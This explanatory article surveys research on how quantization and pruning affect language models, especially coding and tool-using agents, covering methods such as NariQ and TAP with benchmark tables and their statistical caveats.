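Keeping 2% of the weights, in the final layer, at 16 bits raised the average score by 6.57 points and used about 9% more memory. The resulting average was at least 4.77 points higher than that of any other three-bit version of the same student in the study, but the gain recovered only about a third of the points lost to three-bit AWQ. The gain on AIME was two problems, but scores on the larger logic tests also rose, so the benefit is probably real. It may not be specific to the final layer, because the comparison includes no version with a different 2% of the weights at 16 bits.

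The same group made a more controlled comparison in a follow-up, *QuantLRM* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2026). They rounded the weights of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student to three bits, except for 5% kept at 16 bits, and varied only the rule for choosing that 5%. They also used 120 AIME problems instead of 30. The averages below cover AIME, FOLIO, Temporal Sequences and GPQA-Diamond.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | AIME, 120 problems | Average |
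|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest activations | 44.2 | 68.5 |
| Those that fine-tuning changed most | 34.2 | 63.6 |
| Those that fine-tuning changed by a middling amount | 38.3 | 65.1 |
| Those that it changed most or least | 49.2 | 70.3 |

Even with the same number of weights protected, the choice of which ones to protect made a difference of 6.7 points. Protecting only the weights that distillation had changed most was the worst of the four rules. Protecting both those and the weights it had barely changed was the best, perhaps because fine-tuning barely changes some weights that support general abilities such as language and following instructions.

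## Low-bit models on long agent tasks

By November 2026, a three-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B had scored 96.9% on AIME, compared with 97.7% for the BF16 original. As a coding agent, however, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling software tools, so small errors have many chances to spoil the outcome. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) cites both results and proposes a quantization method to close the gap between the two versions.

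### A task with 150 tool calls

The coding tasks come from a benchmark of 113 software jobs in five programming languages, described in Datacurve's *DeepSWE*. The agent gets written instructions and a copy of an open-source project. It reads and edits files, runs commands and commits its changes. The grading software applies those changes to a clean copy and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

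A task takes on average about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. Small losses compound over these steps, as they do in long chains of reasoning. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. An agent would complete 150 steps 86% of the time with p = 0.999, but only 64% of the time with p = 0.997. A loss of about 0.3% per step would be enough to produce the three-bit model's result.

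*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to a given rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is 693 steps when p = 0.999 and 231 when p = 0.997, a cut of two-thirds.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, and neither is true of real agents. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents before and after four-bit quantization on τ²-bench, a test of conversations that involve tool calls. The share of calls to nonexistent tools rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, but the final score stayed flat. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the quantized agent recovered from each error as reliably as the original. With a smaller allowance, the score might have fallen.

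Errors also cluster. Unsloth reports that a heavily quantized Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the BF16 version on the most probable next token about 77% of the time. If disagreements were independent, the two versions would produce the same 32 tokens in a row about 0.02% of the time, but they did so about 8% of the time.

A single error can also fade. Some layers of Qwen3.8-27B keep a running summary of the text instead of a growing attention cache. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when one rounding error was added to this summary, its average effect 129 to 1,024 tokens later was below 5% of its initial size. But with ordinary six-bit rounding of the summary at every token, the model's prediction error kept growing over 64,000 tokens. The paper's own six-bit method almost eliminated this growth, so errors do not inevitably build up over long texts.

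### Where the losses begin

The three-bit file is GSQ-RCO, released by a research group in Austria. Its DeepSWE result comes from tests by Unsloth, which publishes competing files. In the same tests, GSQ-RCO kept 87% of the BF16 score on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

Difficulty may be another reason, besides task length, that DeepSWE exposed more damage than AIME. The BF16 model gets nearly every AIME problem right, so many of them may be well within its ability and remain solvable at lower precision. It solves only about 40% of DeepSWE tasks, and more of those may be near its limit. Separating the effects of difficulty and length would require short and long tasks on which the BF16 model does equally well.

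The loss is small near four bits. Unsloth's files with 4.16 and 3.80 bits per weight solved 90% and 93% as many DeepSWE tasks as BF16, respectively. Kim also cites tests in which Nvidia's four-bit version solved at least as many as BF16 and came within 1.6 points of it on Terminal Bench. Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (August 2026) likewise found that a four-bit file matched BF16 on Terminal Bench. A two-bit file did noticeably worse and wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks that it and BF16 both solved.

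### How NariQ works

NariQ stores weights with an existing method called a trellis code. An ordinary two-bit grid allows each weight only four values, but in a trellis code the value also depends on the bits stored just before the weight's own two, so many more values are possible. At two bits, the average squared error on bell-shaped data is 0.069, and the theoretical minimum is 0.063. A better code could reduce the error only slightly, so Kim concentrated on which errors matter most for an agent.

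To collect calibration text, Kim first recorded the BF16 model working as an agent on open-source software, leaving out every project in DeepSWE. Calibrating on a model's own reasoning had already helped pruned models.

NariQ then measures error only on tokens that the model wrote:

L = average of KL(BF16 ‖ quantized) over the model's own tokens

Suppose an agent writes a 100-token command and receives a 1,900-token file in return. An average over all tokens would give the file 95% of the weight, although the agent never has to write it. NariQ still includes the file in the context when it compares the two models' predictions.

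The third step gives more bits to the modules, or weight matrices, where rounding does the most harm. A rounding error E in a module's weights raises the loss by about ½⟨E, HE⟩, where H is again the Hessian and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The gradient of the loss at that precision is roughly HE. NariQ combines it with the error E′ from rounding the same module at another precision:

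½⟨HE, E − E′⟩ = ½⟨E, HE⟩ − ½⟨HE, E′⟩

The last term is close to zero because errors at different precisions were almost unrelated in the four matrices Kim checked. That leaves the module's own loss. Each extra bit cuts the code's squared error to about a quarter, so an estimate at one precision also predicts the loss at others.

For example, two modules of equal size might have losses of 10 and 1 at three bits, for a total of 11. Giving the first module four bits and the second two changes the losses to about 2.5 and 4, which lowers the total to 6.5 without making the file larger. NariQ searches for the best such allocation across the whole model. At one bit, the damage was much worse than predicted, so Kim kept every linear layer at two bits or more.

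The fourth step applies the same idea within the output layer, which has one row of weights for each of 248,320 tokens. Only about 13% of these tokens appeared in the text the model wrote during the calibration sessions. NariQ sorts the rows into 16 bands by the average probability the model gives each token, and can give each band a different number of bits. This lowered KL by 12.1% at 3.0 bits per weight. Even the rarest tokens keep two bits, because one-bit bands damaged text that used those tokens, such as multilingual text.

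Finally, Kim tuned the scales, which convert the stored codes back into weights, and the model's normalisation weights. An early 2.0-bit file tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, about 20 points below BF16. When Kim switched to a mixture with 30% general material, including mathematics, science and chat, the score rose to 86.0%. Without a score from before tuning, we can't tell whether tuning on coding sessions made the model worse at mathematics or only failed to reverse an earlier loss.

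### Testing NariQ's results

The table gives the number of DeepSWE tasks solved out of 113 and percentage scores on the other two tests.

| Version | DeepSWE | Terminal Bench | AIME 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 bits | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 bits | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 bits | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0 |

The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 55.6 for the full BF16 release, which also includes parts for processing images and predicting several tokens at once. If the result holds up, a capable coding agent can fit on an ordinary graphics card.

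The extra tasks solved at 3.0 and 2.5 bits are almost certainly noise, and these versions could still be modestly worse than BF16. Each version had one attempt per task. The 3.0-bit file's average share of new tests passed was 1.9 points above BF16's, with a standard error of 3.2, so a 95% interval runs from about −4 to +8 points. The 2.5-bit file's interval runs from about −6 to +9. The 2.0-bit file has clearer deficits of 7.3 points on DeepSWE (standard error 3.3) and 10.2 on Terminal Bench (standard error 3.5).

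Another weakness of the comparison with rival files is that it mixes two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools, manage its context and handle errors. Kim ran NariQ in Claude Code but took the rivals' results from Unsloth, which used mini-swe-agent. The difference probably does not explain NariQ's lead, because BF16 solved 44 tasks in one harness and about 45.7 per run in the other. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* also found fairly similar results for Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 28, 31 and 33 of 64 coding tasks in three harnesses. However, imec used an eight-bit version, and a more damaged model might depend more on how well the harness handles malformed tool calls.

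Kim measured KL for every file on the same recorded agent sessions, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the harness. The table compares KL(BF16 ‖ quantized) with DeepSWE results, which are given as a percentage of the tasks that BF16 solved in the same harness.

| File | Bits per weight | KL | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ | 3.00 | 0.0063 | 107 |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 0.0117 | 105 |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 0.0275 | 72 |
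| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 0.0276 | 63 |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 0.0284 | 75 |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.75 | 0.0435 | 61 |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 0.0453 | 54 |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 0.0484 | 24 |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 0.0593 | 32 |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.50 | 0.0623 | 42 |

Three files from different developers, each with a KL of about 0.028, kept 63% to 75% of the original's DeepSWE performance. NariQ's two larger files have much lower KL and did much better. Their lower KL makes it more likely that this advantage is real, although the EXL3 file did far worse than expected from its KL.

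KL has been a less reliable guide for other models. Schwartz (2026) recalls in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* that it did not reliably predict how well quantized versions of the small Qwen3.5-2B worked as coding agents. With the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, two quantized files solved more tasks than a BF16 file in the same format, which ran out of time much more often. Time limits can therefore favour a compressed model if it runs faster. The time limit probably had less effect in Kim's DeepSWE test, which allowed three hours per task, well above the 50-minute average.

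It is also unclear how much of NariQ's performance comes from its focus on agents. At 3.0 bits, switching from an ordinary grid to the trellis code cut KL to less than a third of its previous value. The later changes together cut it by a further factor of 2.7. Kim did not report DeepSWE results for versions without those changes. Testing a version calibrated on ordinary web text, with the same trellis code and file size, would show how much the agent sessions helped.

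Kim both developed and tested NariQ, using only one model, so the results need repeating elsewhere. Results for other models suggest that no bit width is safe or unsafe for every model. Unsloth warns against using its one-bit Qwen3.8-27B files to call tools, because they loop or fail to make the calls. Yet it reports a DeepSWE score of 65.8% for a one-bit file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, well above the roughly 40% that Qwen3.8-27B scores in BF16. Without the DeepSeek model's BF16 score, we can't tell how much quantization lowered its score.

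### Tool use from eight bits to two

Smaller models' performance drops sharply at low precision even on short tasks. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, September 2026) tested three Polish-language models on 67 tasks with five simulated weather tools. The harder tasks mostly needed two to six tool calls, each using an earlier result. One model, Bielik-7B, was pruned and distilled from another, Bielik-11B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

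| Nominal bits | Bielik-11B | Bielik-7B | PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.6 | 44.8 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 83.6 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 52.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 53.7 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 14.9 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between three and two bits. These bit counts are approximate because the quantized files keep some weights at higher precision. For example, Unsloth's "Q2" file for Qwen3.8-27B averages 2.85 bits per weight. The collapse therefore does not contradict NariQ's result at 2.5 bits, which also came from a larger model and a different code.

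The models failed in different ways, so a safeguard designed around one model's failures could easily miss the other's. At two bits, Bielik-11B gave a final answer at the first step, before using any tool, in 37 of its 64 failures. These answers nearly always contained an invented temperature, forecast or alert, and 18 of them followed the pattern of an example sentence in the model's instructions. Bielik-7B's failures were longer, typically lasting four steps and 9,139 tokens.

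Bielik-11B's dip at four bits is harder to interpret. The difference between the four-bit and three-bit scores was no longer statistically significant once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. In those runs, the model always chose the most probable token. When Prejzner sampled tokens at random instead, the number of tasks solved varied more with the seed than between the eight-bit and three-bit versions. Across three seeds, the eight-bit version solved 8, 49 and 48 tasks, and the three-bit version solved 13, 43 and 51.

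Scoring rules also had large effects. On one set of ten tasks, the eight-bit Bielik-11B passed two under the original rules and nine after Prejzner accepted correct numbers in the wrong data format. An earlier version of the benchmark penalised harmless rounding, which made the collapse appear to start between four and three bits. After Prejzner fixed the rounding penalty, the difference between four and three bits was no longer significant.

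### Similar scores with different bugs fixed

Quantization, like post-training, can change which tasks a model solves while its score stays steady. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues, June 2026) tested six models with 13 kinds of quantization on repairing Java programs. Each model wrote ten possible fixes for each bug, and a bug counted as repaired if any fix passed all its tests. The models wrote each fix directly, without calling tools, so the study tests coding rather than long agent work.

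On 525 bugs from real projects, Llama 3 8B repaired 61 before quantization and 58 after quantization with one four-bit method, but the two versions repaired only 29 of the same bugs. Random sampling probably does not explain most of this difference. With an eight-bit attention cache, the same model repaired 60 bugs, and its consistency score implies that about 56 of them were among the original 61. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that four-bit quantization can also change the tool use and types of failure of agents that run and revise their code, even when their final accuracy stays the same.

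Results at two and three bits depended heavily on the model. A three-bit method reduced the larger Llama model's repairs from 80 to 3, but the larger DeepSeek coding model's only from 81 to 73. One four-bit method raised the smaller DeepSeek model's repairs from 43 to 82. Quantization is unlikely to have nearly doubled the model's skill, so the original may have failed some repairs for a reason other than skill, such as the format of its answers.

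Every kind of quantization in this study also increased running time and energy use, even though some cut the memory needed for the weights by about 85%. With one three-bit method, the larger DeepSeek model took almost ten times as long on the real-project bugs. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues used default settings and processed one request at a time, which may have used the hardware inefficiently.

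### Pruned agents

Pruning can make each of an agent's steps faster but increase the number of steps. In *TAP* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues pruned agents trained with reinforcement learning for one of two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks through text, and in WebShop, it must find and buy a suitable product. The researchers removed whole channels from the feed-forward layers. Without retraining, the 7-billion-parameter agents failed completely on both tests once 80% of these channels were removed.

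TAP removes the channels in three stages and retrains the agent after each one. The usual method, distillation on the original agent's written answers, trains the pruned agent to continue the original's text, but the pruned agent later has to continue its own. In a 1.5-billion-parameter WebShop agent, this training reduced the distillation loss by about 84%, yet 87% to 93% of the agent's steps still contained malformed actions.

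TAP instead uses on-policy distillation. The pruned agent writes responses to situations from the original agent's recorded sessions, and training reduces KL(pruned ‖ original) on those responses. The software does not carry out the pruned agent's actions, so its mistakes cannot lead to situations that the original never encountered. After retraining, TAP recalculates which channels matter before removing more.

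After 80% of its channels were removed, an agent trained by working through whole ALFWorld tasks on its own solved 49.8% of familiar kinds of task, compared with 76.2% for TAP. Only 1.3% of the agent's steps had a malformed action, but 95% of its failed attempts ran until the step limit, so it had learned to produce well-formed actions without making enough progress.

The table gives TAP's results for the 7-billion-parameter agents. GPU time includes failed attempts and is relative to the original agent.

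| Channels removed | ALFWorld success kept | Steps per task | GPU time per success | WebShop success kept | Steps per task | GPU time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.8 | 1.00 | 100% | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 99.2% | 13.6 | 0.78 | 88.0% | 7.0 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 80.7% | 21.6 | 1.61 | 79.9% | 6.1 | 0.71 |

With 80% of its channels pruned, the ALFWorld agent generated tokens 2.26 times as fast. But it needed almost twice as many steps and failed more often, so each success took 61% more GPU time. On WebShop, where the number of steps hardly changed, pruning still saved time.

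These tasks took about 6 to 22 steps, far fewer than a DeepSWE task. Li and colleagues also aimed to preserve only the skill each agent needed, and they tested each agent only in its own setting. The agents may have lost many other abilities, and the same amount of pruning could do much more harm to a coding agent that has to work on unfamiliar projects.
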